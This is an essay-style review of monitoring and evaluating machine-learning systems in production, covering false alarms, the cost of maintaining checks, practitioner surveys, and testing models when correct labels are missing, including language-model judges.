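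Shankar and colleagues say GATE reduced alert fatigue among on-call engineers, but they give no before-and-after counts of alerts or responses. In GATE's first week on a new pipeline, its alerts seemed almost random because it had too few past days for comparison. They suggest that simple limits, such as a 30% drop in completeness, may be more useful until GATE has enough past days to compare.

### False alarms and true but unimportant ones

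Suppose an update to the payment app stops sending the phone's screen size, which the fraud model barely uses. A warning about the empty column is correct, but the team can safely ignore it. Researchers disagree about how to count such a warning.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, counts a warning about a real slowdown as true even if staff marked it "wontfix". *A Dataset of Performance Measurements and Alerts from Mozilla (Data Artifact)* (2025) labels a warning false only if staff marked it "invalid", for example because it came from noise. Under Shankar and colleagues' narrower definition of a true alarm, described earlier, the screen-size warning would be a false alarm. The gravitational-wave researchers also take the narrower view, and they attribute their high false-alarm rate to real features in the data that they don't consider problems.

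The choice of definition can greatly change the measured precision. If 100 of the 199 alarms counted as false in the fraud example were correct but trivial, precision would be 18% by Meta's definition and 59% by Mozilla's.

*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) used another rule to test data checks on Microsoft's pipelines. The researchers took 2,000 columns with 60 past runs each and counted every warning on these runs as a false alarm, reasoning that engineers would have caught and repaired any serious fault. They inspected a sample by hand and found no faults. This is a practical way to measure false alarms without labels, but it miscounts a warning as false when the check finds a fault the engineers missed. A sample would have to be large to rule out such faults. If 0.5% of runs had a hidden fault, 100 randomly chosen runs would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

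False alarms and unimportant ones also need different responses. A check that fires on Black Friday needs a better comparison, whereas the screen-size check works correctly and its alerts only need to be less urgent. Google's schemas let engineers mark a column as planned, experimental, in production or no longer in use, because a fault matters more at some stages than at others. Engineers have to keep the mark current, because a serious fault will look minor if the fraud team starts to rely on an experimental column and forgets to change its status.

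### What the usual remedies let through

The simplest remedy is a looser threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the fraud team's drift check accepted a daily mean payment of 32 to 58 euros. A threshold of four would raise the upper limit to about 62 euros, so the Black Friday mean of 61 would pass. But the check would then miss some errors it now catches. For example, if a bug sent one payment in 300 in cents instead of euros, the mean would rise from 45 to only about 60 euros.

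Whether a looser threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If it reduces the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% and the share of faults caught from 90% to 60%, precision rises from 18% to 60%. Over 10,000 nights, the team avoids 179 false alarms but misses 15 more faults, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less harm than about 12 false alarms. Engineers at Meta preferred one threshold for every column because it was simpler, but the best threshold varied greatly between datasets, and they spent months adjusting it.

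Grouping alerts works well when one bug affects many columns, but less well when only one column breaks, which Shankar and colleagues say is typical of engineering bugs. Suppose a group has 50 columns, each normally about 0.8 standard deviations from its average. If one column jumps to 15, the group's average rises only to about 1.1, which could easily go unnoticed. The other 49 columns may carry enough information to keep the model accurate overall, but not necessarily for every customer. If alerts are instead merged after they fire, two faults on the same night may appear as one alert, and an engineer may close it after repairing only one of them.

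A more ambitious remedy is to warn only when the model's quality is likely to suffer. This would prevent the screen-size warning, and Shankar and colleagues used the same criterion to decide which days were bad. This approach can still miss a fault that harms few people, because an overall measure can improve while the catch rate for Portuguese cards falls sharply. It can also miss a fault in a column that matters little now but becomes important after the next retraining.

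Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays misses faults that recur every week. If a supplier's system fails every weekend, the missing data soon become part of the baseline for weekends.

### Live alert records from 2025 and 2026

The newest production figures come from related kinds of alert and vary widely. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts failures among more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. In one month, after an initial settling-in period, it gave 50 alerts and engineers confirmed 40, a precision of 80%. With so few alerts, the long-run figure could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The team chose a threshold that favoured precision because every false alarm led to substantial work, such as moving jobs to other machines.

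*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports much lower precision for alerts about misuse of a security product. Over five months, investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from hand-written rules and 173 from a new model. They found that 3.7% of the rules' alerts were correct, compared with 13.3% of the model's. The model also raised 57.6% fewer alerts. If the reviewed alerts were typical, for every 100 alerts from the rules, about four were real cases, while the model would raise 42 alerts in the same period, of which between five and six were real. The model's higher precision therefore probably didn't come just from raising fewer alerts, though most of its alerts were still false.

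*AlertGuardian* (2026) analysed nine days of alerts from more than 200 cloud systems at an unnamed company, which had 200,000 alert rules. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day but had no failures. Many of these alerts stayed on permanently or came back at regular intervals, for instance after routine restarts.

Meta now measures the precision of individual checks on its software releases. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), an automated process labels each verdict as right or wrong, and the owner of a check can see its false-alarm rate. Before changing a check, the owner can run the new version on 30 days of past measurements, which include known incidents. With one measurement per minute, 30 days is a lot of evidence. It would be very little for a check that runs once a night, because a check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 21% chance of giving no false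 alarms in 30 nights.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry writing, still lists repeated alerts, multiple alerts for a single failure and the choice of thresholds as open problems.

### Faults that no check caught

Precision is easier to measure than recall because engineers only have to look at the alerts. Recall also requires the total number of faults, including those that raised no alarm. The GPU system's developers don't publish its recall because the company keeps its total number of failures confidential. With the same 80% precision, the system could have caught most of that month's failures if there were 45, or one in ten if there were 400.

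Even a team with full access to its own records knows only about the faults that somebody noticed. In the example of 10,000 nights, the check gives no warning on 9,756 nights, five of which have a fault. An engineer who inspected those 9,756 nights at random would have to go through about 2,000, on average, to find one fault. A team is more likely to learn of a missed fault from a customer's complaint or a fall in revenue, and a fault that causes neither may never be recorded.

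## The cost of setting up and maintaining checks

Someone has to write each check, connect it to the pipeline and choose its limits, then adjust those limits whenever the data change for a good reason. Every run uses computing power, and every alert takes up someone's time. A team can maintain only a limited number of checks, which may be one reason so many models run without any.

### Monitoring some models but not others

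For *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, recruiting 63 through social media and paying the other 28 through Prolific. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitor machine learning systems in production. This includes 47% who use automated methods, 19% who monitor by hand (as an engineer on a fraud team might by looking at a chart of blocked payments every Monday), 9% who rely on user feedback and 2% who combine these methods.

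About three-quarters of people who monitor reported seeing a system run into trouble in production, compared with fewer than half of those who don't. Monitoring may reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, or people may start monitoring after a problem. If the first explanation is right, not having noticed problems doesn't show that a team can do without monitoring.

An earlier survey found much less monitoring. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2022. The 161 who answered the question about monitoring said that, on average, models were monitored in 38.7% of the projects they had put into production. About a third chose the lowest band, under 20%, and 19% chose the highest, 80% or more. According to Naveed and colleagues,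 a related paper by Zimelewicz and colleagues, also based on 188 practitioners, found that most production models were not monitored.

Both results can be right, because one counts people and the other is about models. Suppose ten engineers look after five models each. Two monitor none, five monitor only their most important model, and three monitor all five. Eight of the ten can truthfully say they monitor models, but only 20 of the 50 models are monitored. Engineers short of time might well divide their attention like this, though neither survey covered how people choose which models to monitor.

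The 38.7% is an average of people's percentages, so it isn't strictly a share of models either. Someone who monitors their only model counts as much as someone with nine unmonitored ones. Those two people would average 50%, although only one of their ten models is monitored.

Kalinowski and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 38.5% to 38.8%, which is far too narrow for 161 answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, the interval would run from 34% to 43%, which is still below half. The two surveys are also about three years apart and drew on different countries, so part of the difference between them may be real.

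### What people find hard about monitoring

Naveed and colleagues asked the people who monitor to describe their challenges in their own words, and sorted the answers into four themes:

- 40% concerned operational overhead, such as learning and adapting tools, storing data and dealing with false alarms;
- 31% concerned setup, such as choosing metrics and alert thresholds;
- 21% concerned connecting monitoring tools to the rest of the system;
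- 8% concerned the quality and availability of data, including missing ground truth.

Only 34% of the 91 participants, about 31 people, answered this question. The shares are probably of comments rather than people, because they add up to 100% even though one person could raise several challenges. Even if each person had raised exactly one, 40% would be about 12 people and 31% about ten, a difference too small to show whether overhead or setup is the bigger burden.

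The overhead theme also includes other reasons for dropping a check, such as alert fatigue and the cost of labelling data, so the 40% doesn't measure upkeep alone. The question went only to people who monitor, so it missed anyone who had decided monitoring was too expensive to start.

Respondents to the 2022 survey reported more of the difficulties of getting started. They gave 112 answers about problems with monitoring, of which 23% concerned having to develop their own tools and 16% concerned choosing and evaluating metrics. Only two answers were about a lack of time, and none of the published categories is about false alarms. This is consistent with the respondents having left most of their models unmonitored, since unmonitored models don't produce false alarms.

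Respondents to the 2025 survey also chose which improvements they wanted in monitoring tools from a list of eight options. Automatic setup and deployment came first, with 19% of the choices. An even split would have given each option 12.5%, so this is a fairly mild preference.

### Writing a check and connecting it

A rule against negative account ages takes a minute to write, but much of what people know about their data is harder to put into code. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations, including banks and online retailers. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and in five of the groups, at least some knowledge of how the system should behave existed only in people's heads.

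Only two groups had turned such knowledge into automatic rules. One knew, for example, that about 5% of its model's predictions should be positive, so a jump to 20% would mean that something was wrong with the model or that the population it was scoring had changed.

Suppose an analyst on the fraud team knows that payments at ski resorts triple every February. To turn this into a check, an engineer has to learn about the pattern from the analyst, then decide which merchants count as ski resorts and how large an increase is normal. Showing the analyst a chart of the payments takes less work and gives similar protection, but it doesn't help when the analyst is on holiday or has left.

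People may also disagree about what a check should require. In two focus groups, data scientists wanted predictions to match the true rate of events, while business staff might want a steady number of actions. If fraud doubled, a good fraud model would block about twice as many payments. A check that expected a steady number of blocked payments would then fail, even though the model was working correctly.

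A finished check still needs a supply of data. In the 2022 survey, 71% of respondents said their organisation had no MLOps practices, which are methods for automating the release and upkeep of models. Engineers at those organisations probably had to connect each new monitor to its data by hand. Cannavale and colleagues found that the effort of integration also puts people off specialised testing tools.

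One of the 2025 respondents complained about the lack of ready-made monitoring tools for small systems. Connecting a monitor can take as much work for a model that scores 100 payments a day as for one that scores a million, so the owners of small systems get less for their effort.

Participants told Naveed and colleagues that they often monitor generative AI by hand because suitable automatic tools are hard to find. One participant, who worked on a system that retrieves documents before answering, said that answers varied too much from one field to another for a generic monitor to work.

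### Choosing limits and rules

A ready-made tool saves the work of writing checks, but someone still has to configure it. In *Project smells*, van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied mllint, a tool that inspects a machine learning project's code and organisation without running the project. They analysed its reports on eight projects at the bank ING and surveyed 22 users, 14 of whom worked at ING.

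False alarms and slow configuration were the main things that discouraged people from using tools of this kind, and each made the other worse. With the default settings, users got a flood of warnings, many about trivial matters such as spaces at the end of a line. Switching off the unhelpful rules took time and required knowing which rules mattered. This was especially difficult for teams, whose members disagreed about which ones did. Even mllint had a false alarm in its check for automated builds and tests, so the researchers left that category out of their results.

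These tools check code and project setup, not data or trained models, and 22 people is a small sample. But the fraud team would face the same choice with a library that proposes a range check for each of its 200 columns. Reviewing the proposals at three minutes each would take ten hours. Accepting them all would take no time at first, but the team might later spend far more than ten hours dealing with false alarms.

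Van Oort and colleagues suggest that tools should adapt to the kind of project. Their respondents rated automated tests as moderately important for a proof of concept and very important for a system in production. A preset for early projects could therefore leave out many rules. Presets help less with data checks, because whether it is normal for 2% of account ages to be missing depends on the company.

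### Updating checks that used to work

A check can stop working even when nobody on the team has changed anything. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses, programs that run a model on test cases and calculate its scores. They used a language model to sort 16,560 bug reports, requests and questions from GitHub by cause, after comparing its choices with human labels on a sample.

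Changes or failures in outside libraries, services and data sources caused 7.6% of these issues, or about 1,250. In one case, the site that hosted a test dataset changed its configuration, which made the dataset unavailable to a widely used harness and broke the evaluation, even though the harness's code had not changed.

Missing features accounted for 24.3% of the issues and poor documentation for 20.3%, so upkeep after outside changes was far from the most common complaint. But Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how long each issue took to resolve, which might be five minutes or a week.

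Tools that do more seem to need more upkeep. Platforms that cover every kind of evaluation had about 435 issues each, compared with about 116 for libraries that calculate a single type of score. The platforms have more parts that can break, though they may also have more users to report problems.

A check that crashes at least gets attention. A check that calculates the wrong score can go unnoticed, and errors of this kind made up 8.3% of the issues. One example is a function for measuring how well a model outlines objects in images. It should have calculated intersection over union:

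$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of pixels the model correctly marks as part of the object, $FP$ the number it marks wrongly and $FN$ the number it misses. The function left out $FP$. If a model marked all 100 pixels of an object and another 100 pixels of background, it would score 100% instead of 50%. The function gave no error message, and a user found the mistake only by comparing its results with those of another implementation. Maintaining a check therefore includes testing the check itself from time to time.

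Legitimate changes can also make an old limit wrong. Only five of the 57 harnesses can raise an alert when a score falls from one run to the next. Zhao and colleagues point out that such alerts need a stable baseline, but the expected score shifts whenever someone updates the model, its instructions or the test data. If the fraud team starts serving a country where fraud is harder to detect, its overall catch rate might fall from 71.5% to 69% even though nothing is broken. An engineer then has to choose a new baseline, and engineers who do this too readily will also accept real declines.

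It can be hard to tell whether a change will last. A focus group participant described models that retrained during a temporary event, adapted to it and performed worse once it ended. A team that loosens a check to fit such an event may have to tighten it again a few weeks later.

### Computing and storage

Respondents to the 2025 survey also mentioned the cost of computing and of storing large volumes of monitoring data. A range check on a table of payments is cheap to run, but a check that uses a language model to judge another model's answers can cost much more, because the company pays for each judgement. About 61% of the harnesses studied by Zhao and colleagues support judges, which can be language models.

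A team can save money by judging only a sample of replies, but it will then miss some rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies a day and one in 1,000, or about 100 in total, is seriously wrong. Judging a random sample of 1,000 replies costs a hundredth as much as judging them all, but there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the bad ones. Sampling works much better for a fault that affects 5% of replies, since the same sample would contain about 50 examples.

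### Investigating alerts

An alert takes longer to investigate when nobody can see how the parts of a system fit together. Five of the seven focus groups in Leest and colleagues' study said they lacked an overview of their systems. One participant recalled "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened" after a change in the settings for incoming data passed through several stages and caused false positive predictions. That participant's group was the only one the researchers rated as advanced in monitoring.

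Two other groups used pipeline software that automatically generated diagrams of how data move from one table to the next. When one of these groups noticed that its model was using less data than before, it used the diagram to quickly find the filter responsible.

Engineers may also need help interpreting an alert. Participants said they asked business analysts whether a sales campaign or a supply problem could explain a change in the data. On the fraud team, getting an answer to a ten-minute question could take all afternoon if the analyst was in meetings.

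Some of the information engineers need is already recorded. One participant's team kept track of every version of its settings but had not linked those records to the alerts. Listing the past day's changes beside each alert could shorten many searches for the cause and would probably take little work to set up.

Naveed and colleagues asked participants how long it takes to find and fix a problem in production. One or two days was the answer from 44%, while 16% said less than a day and 39% said three days or more. Participants were recalling elapsed time, so a problem that took three days may have needed only a few hours of work. The question was also about real problems, and engineers can often dismiss a false alarm sooner.

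### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that over a certain number of runs a check catches $c$ faults and raises $a$ alerts, each of which takes $t$ hours to investigate. Upkeep takes another $u$ hours. If a missed fault costs $L$ hours more than one caught early, the check saves time on average when

$$c\,L > a\,t + u$$

If a weekly job had the same invented fault and false-alarm rates as the fraud team's check in the earlier example, its check would catch 0.45 faults on average and raise 2.44 alerts over 100 runs, or nearly two years. At an hour per alert and three hours of upkeep over the whole period, the team would spend 5.44 hours on the check.

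The check is worth keeping if a missed fault loses the team more than about 12 hours. It saves nine hours if a missed fault loses 20, but only 2.25 hours if a missed fault loses five. In the five-hour case, the team would have to reduce the false alarms or drop the check even if upkeep took no time, because the alerts alone take 2.44 hours.

Three hours of upkeep in 100 weeks is less than two minutes a week, which is a low estimate for data that change often. An hour per alert may also be low if the engineer has to trace a fault through several teams' systems. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

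| Assumption | Hours spent over 100 runs | Break-even cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.44 | 12 hours |
| Upkeep takes 10 hours, not 3 | 12.44 | 28 hours |
| Each alert takes 4 hours, not 1 | 12.76 | 28 hours |
| Writing the check takes another 16 hours | 21.44 | 48 hours |
| Ten models share the 3 hours of upkeep | 2.74 | 6 hours |

The last row shows how much teams could save by using a shared platform, as Breck and colleagues recommended. They would save less if each model needs its own limits, because they could share the code but would still have to adjust the limits for each model.

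The cost of a missed fault should also include lost money and harm to customers. If an hour of an engineer's time costs 100 euros, a fault that loses the company 20,000 euros equals 200 hours of work, and every version of the check in the table is worth having. For a model that sorts internal documents, a missed fault may mean only an afternoon of repairs, and no version except perhaps the shared one would be worth having.

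A worthwhile check can look useless to the people who run it. In the original example, the check has a 64% chance of catching nothing in 100 weeks. If so, the team would have spent three hours on upkeep and about two on false alarms. An engineer who judges the check by that experience would probably switch it off, even if the team would lose 20 hours to a missed fault. A company with 20 similar models could judge better by pooling their records, since it would expect about nine catches over the same period.

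## Checking models when correct answers are missing

A team can count the faults that a check catches or misses only if someone eventually learns which of the model's answers were wrong, and often nobody does. The correct answers, or labels, may arrive late or cost too much to collect, experts may disagree about them, or the task may have no single correct answer. Schema checks, range checks and smoke tests work in all four cases because they don't use labels. Model checks usually do, and the number a team can still rely on depends on why the labels are missing.

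### Labels that arrive late

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. They collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in live or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. One of the 20 helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. Its developers learn of mistakes only from the consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

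A team in this position can still test a new model on old cases whose outcomes it knows, but it can't tell how well the model is doing this week, and early figures can be misleading. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a week and the fraud team's model blocks 700, which investigators quickly confirm. Customers report 40% of the other 300 within a week. The team then knows of 820 frauds, so the model seems to have caught 85% of frauds, when it actually caught 70%.

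If a worse model then blocks only 600, customers report 160 of the 400 it missed, and the early catch rate is 79%. An engineer who compares that with last quarter's final figure of 70% will think the model has improved. Comparing the two weeks' figures at seven days shows the decline, from 85% to 79%. This works as long as customers keep reporting fraud at the same speed.

### Labels that cost too much

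Pan and colleagues report that two of the 20 systems required months of collecting and labelling data, because regulated fields have little public data. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. One of the other five teams built its benchmark from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

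A small labelled set can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to check one answer from a legal research tool. Checking 200 answers takes about 33 hours, and if 90% are correct, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 3,500 answers, or more than 570 hours. Estimates for subgroups are the least precise. If 5% of questions concern tax law, the sample of 200 contains about ten of them, too few to judge the tool's answers on tax.

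Some teams generate test cases instead. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at Microsoft and 332 survey responses, 182 of which covered products built on language models. Of those 182 respondents, 42.1% reported depending heavily on synthetic test data, which often comes from a language model. Synthetic questions cost little, but they can leave out entire groups of users. If the model never produces a question that mixes two languages, the test set can't show that the product handles such questions badly.

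### Labels that experts dispute

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners to decide whether a hypothetical model was ready for release. The model names the room in a photograph to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. In one example, the model had called a kitchen a dining room. One participant would stop counting this as an error once they understood why the model had made it. Another would accept a wrong answer if the model gave 60% to dining room and 39% to kitchen. A third pointed out that what people call a dining room depends on their culture.

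Such disputes can decide whether a model passes. Suppose people disagree about 100 of 1,000 test photographs, and the model is right on 880 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy could be from 88% to 98%, depending on who labels the disputed 100. The model could therefore pass or fail the standard set by one participant, who wanted at least 95% because blind users' safety was at stake.

Accuracy on the 900 clear photographs is about 98% no matter who labels them, so the team can still use that figure to compare two models. Finding the clear ones takes at least two labels per photograph, which adds to the cost. If the team sets the others aside and most of them show open-plan homes, it will have stopped testing the model for people who live in such homes.

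The participants dealt with disagreement in different ways. One treated the rate at which people agree with each other as the most a model could achieve, while another let the business that would use the model decide what was "good enough". None of them had a precise way to judge how serious each kind of failure was.

People can agree on every label and still disagree about what the model should do to be fair. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at one South American company. Most of the company's methods for testing fairness were ad hoc. One interviewee said the team didn't always have clear metrics, and another said bad metrics had given a false impression that the model was performing well.

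Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, but these can conflict. Suppose two groups of customers each make 10,000 payments, with 200 frauds in group A and 100 in group B. The fraud model catches 70% of the frauds in each group and blocks no genuine payments, so it blocks 140 payments from A and 70 from B. This satisfies equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in both groups, but violates statistical parity, which requires the model to block the same share of payments in both. The team can measure all these rates accurately, but it has no basis for setting a pass mark for fairness until somebody chooses a definition.

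### Outputs with no single correct answer

A customer's question to a chatbot can have a dozen good replies, so a test that compares the chatbot's reply with a stored one will reject many good replies. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. In the survey, 36.7% of respondents reported difficulty deciding what counts as a correct answer.

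Teams can still check particular properties of a reply, such as whether it has the required format, avoids a banned phrase or links to a page that exists. Pan and colleagues note that programming agents are unusually easy to check because a team can compile the code and run its tests. Teams rely much more on guesswork when they score overall quality or decide what score is acceptable.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models from other companies. Thirteen had trouble defining what to measure or what "good" meant. One team settled on groundedness, whether the customer's own documents support an answer, because it was the measure that colleagues objected to least. A grounded answer can still be useless. A customer who asks how to close an account might get an accurate paragraph about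 opening one.

People's standards can also change while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. In their task, a language model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet. EvalGen suggested criteria and generated several checks for each. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their grades.

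In a study by Shankar and colleagues, two participants started with a rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Five participants, including these two, wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but the tool made them finish the process and start a new one. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out some of those criteria only by grading.

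People can also agree on a written rule but mean different things by it. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the # character and so enforced only the second person's rule.

Criteria drift makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose a chatbot team marks 20 of 100 replies as failures, relaxes its rule about tone, and then marks 12 of the next version's 100 replies as failures. The chatbot may not have improved, and to find out, the team has to grade the old replies again under the new rule. Criteria may drift less in established teams, since these participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, on a task that most of them hadn't chosen.

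### What teams do instead

Earlier interviews show that teams worked around missing correct answers before they built products on language models. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners before designing Zeno, a tool for testing models on chosen kinds of input. The table compares their methods with those in the two newer studies.

| Study | Sample | Methods reported |
|---|---|---|
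| Cabrera and colleagues | 18 machine learning practitioners | Trying their own inputs: 11; building test sets for particular behaviours: 10 |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 people building on language models | User feedback: 17; expert review: 15; automated tests: 13; informal checks: 12; language-model judges: 3 |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 survey respondents with agents in live or pilot use | Human review: 74%; language-model judges: 52%; rules: 42% |

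Language-model judges, which grade another model's output, are much more common in the survey of agent developers than in the 2026 paper's interviews, but the samples are small and the methods differ. Only 31 of the 86 respondents with deployed agents answered the question about evaluation, so the true share using judges could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Respondents also chose from a list of options, and many came to the survey through events for agent builders, where judges are probably popular.

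Human judgement is common in all three samples. Other substitutes for ground truth include drift checks, metamorphic tests, live experiments and language-model judges. None of these substitutes measures correctness directly, so a wrong model can pass any of them.

### Drift checks and altered inputs

A drift check on inputs compares today's data with earlier data, so it can miss a change like the thefts at petrol stations. It also won't flag a model that was wrong from the start if the team uses the first weeks of live data as its baseline.

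The room-naming model was trained on bright, professional photographs from the web, but blind users would take theirs at home with ordinary cameras. The choice of baseline matters here because comparing live photographs with the training set could reveal this difference on the first day, while comparing each week with launch week would not. Only two of the 18 participants raised the risk that unintended changes such as poor lighting could affect the model. Some saw no need to worry because they would collect representative training data. Three-quarters of the 14 more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them.

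Metamorphic tests check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a fraud model that gives every payment a score of 0 passes a test that converts euros to dollars, because the score doesn't change. It also passes a test that requires the score not to fall when an account is made newer. A test that requires some change to raise the score would catch this model, but a model that raises the score for the wrong customers could still pass.

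Practitioners seldom describe such tests in interviews, and few of the public test files used metamorphic tests as their main technique. Only three of Balayn and colleagues' participants tested their explanations of a failure by altering images or finding new ones. One would cover everything in a kitchen photograph that wasn't white and see whether the model became more confident that the photograph showed a kitchen. If so, the model was probably relying on the colour white, and its training data needed more kitchens of other colours. Unlike held-out accuracy, this kind of test can show that a model gave a correct answer for a bad reason.

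When people disagree about the correct answer, they may also disagree about the metamorphic rule. A fairness test might change an applicant's recorded gender and require the same decision. De Souza Santos and colleagues warn that changing such attributes can produce unrealistic cases and false alarms. For example, if a test changes a pregnant patient's recorded gender to male, the model may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to bias.

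### Spot checks and user feedback

A human spot check measures whether one person accepts one set of outputs. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, 50 random checks have a 36% chance of missing it. The risk is often greater when people make up the inputs, because they tend to try what they expect users to ask.

Spot checks can be very good at finding a fault that somebody knows to look for. The head of technology at a speech-training company told Cabrera and colleagues that the team recorded its own audio to compare transcription services. The team later had to leave Google's service because an update stopped it from detecting "um", which the product needed. Most customers of a transcription service probably don't want "um" in their transcripts, so a general accuracy score might not have shown the problem.

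Reviewers can also share a blind spot. One team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues thought its chatbot's tone was fine until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. More checks by the same team might never have revealed this. Developers can also see a fault in something a user likes. At another company, developers saw their system do something only roughly related to the user's request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

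Van der Maden and colleagues argue that language models make informal checks necessary, and that these checks should be supported rather than replaced. They are right that somebody has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can measure it. One interviewee checked a creative writing assistant systematically by running the same kind of prompt for different characters and marking each result in a spreadsheet, though even a careful spreadsheet covers only the cases its author thought of.

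User feedback covers more cases but gives less detail about each one. An interviewee who worked on legal research said that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several possible failures occurred. A thumbs-up can be worse, because a user who doesn't know the law may approve a confident but wrong answer. Customer complaints give more detail, but Cabrera and colleagues found that the 12 participants whose teams received them through customer service had trouble reproducing the faults.

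### Live experiments

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, the teams without benchmarks relied on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. An A/B test measures what people do, such as whether they accept a suggestion or come back the next day. A/B tests make sense for a product that aims to save time, because the team can time the whole task with and without the product.

Measures of user behaviour can improve while the answers get worse. Suppose a new support chatbot reduces the share of customers who ask for a human from 30% to 20%. It may be solving more problems, or it may be giving wrong answers so confidently that customers leave satisfied and discover the mistake a month later. A two-week experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it ends before customers discover the mistake. The insurance agent's developers would have the same problem if they counted only how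 many requests clinicians submitted.

In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 49.7% of respondents reported a large gap between the metrics they used before release and the live metrics they used afterwards, and 30.3% said live metrics gave only weak signals of output quality. When the two kinds of metric disagree, a team can't assume the live one is right, so it has to read some of the outputs.

### Language models as judges

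A judge can grade thousands of outputs in the time a lawyer takes to check a few. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the usual way to test one, which is to compare its grades with human grades:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{outputs that the judge and the human grade alike}}{\text{all outputs graded by both}}$$

High agreement with human graders doesn't show that a judge model catches bad outputs. If the graders accept 95 of 100 replies, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad replies. Teams therefore need to measure both the share of bad outputs the judge catches and the share of good ones it rejects. A judge that agrees perfectly with human graders will also repeat their mistakes. If the graders don't recognise that a court case is invented, the judge can accept it too and still agree with them 100% of the time.

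Shankar and colleagues report the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs wrongly failed by the sets of checks that EvalGen selected on two tasks. These checks can be ordinary code or instructions to a language model. On a medical task, people had marked 27 of 84 outputs as bad. The checks caught nine of them (a third) and wrongly failed about six good outputs (10%). About 69 outputs passed, and 18 of those (26%) were bad, compared with 32% before checking. On a task about product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones.

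These figures come from a 2024 prototype, and newer models may do better. But a stronger model can't fix a vague criterion like the one about hashtags or judge evidence it doesn't have. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of newer methods, notes that an ordinary judge is given only a fixed set of material. If a chatbot writes that it has issued a refund, the judge can assess the wording but can't look up the payment. Judges that work as agents can search for such evidence, though the survey found that their advantage over ordinary judges was uneven on tests based on human preferences.

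Language models used as judges also raise false alarms. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 65.6% of respondents reported that these evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts to show whether a failure was real. Repeating an evaluation can reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers.

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a judge also used human reviewers. Some had the judge rate its confidence in each response, then sent experts the uncertain ones and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would see the mistakes the judge was confident about. The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the judge is confident about 9,000 responses and wrong about 90 of them. If experts review a random 2% (180 responses), there is a 16% chance that they see none of the mistakes.

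Of the 31 survey respondents, 52% used judges and 39% combined them with human review. About four respondents' teams, then, apparently rely on judges without human review.

### Why few people complain about missing labels

In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 8% of the reported monitoring challenges concerned data quality and availability, including missing ground truth. If missing ground truth causes so much trouble, we might expect more people to mention it.

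One explanation is that teams without labels don't attempt the checks that need them, so they have no difficulties to report. The question also went only to people who already monitored their systems. An interviewee in the 2026 study described colleagues who gave up on measuring relevance because it was too hard, and said that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

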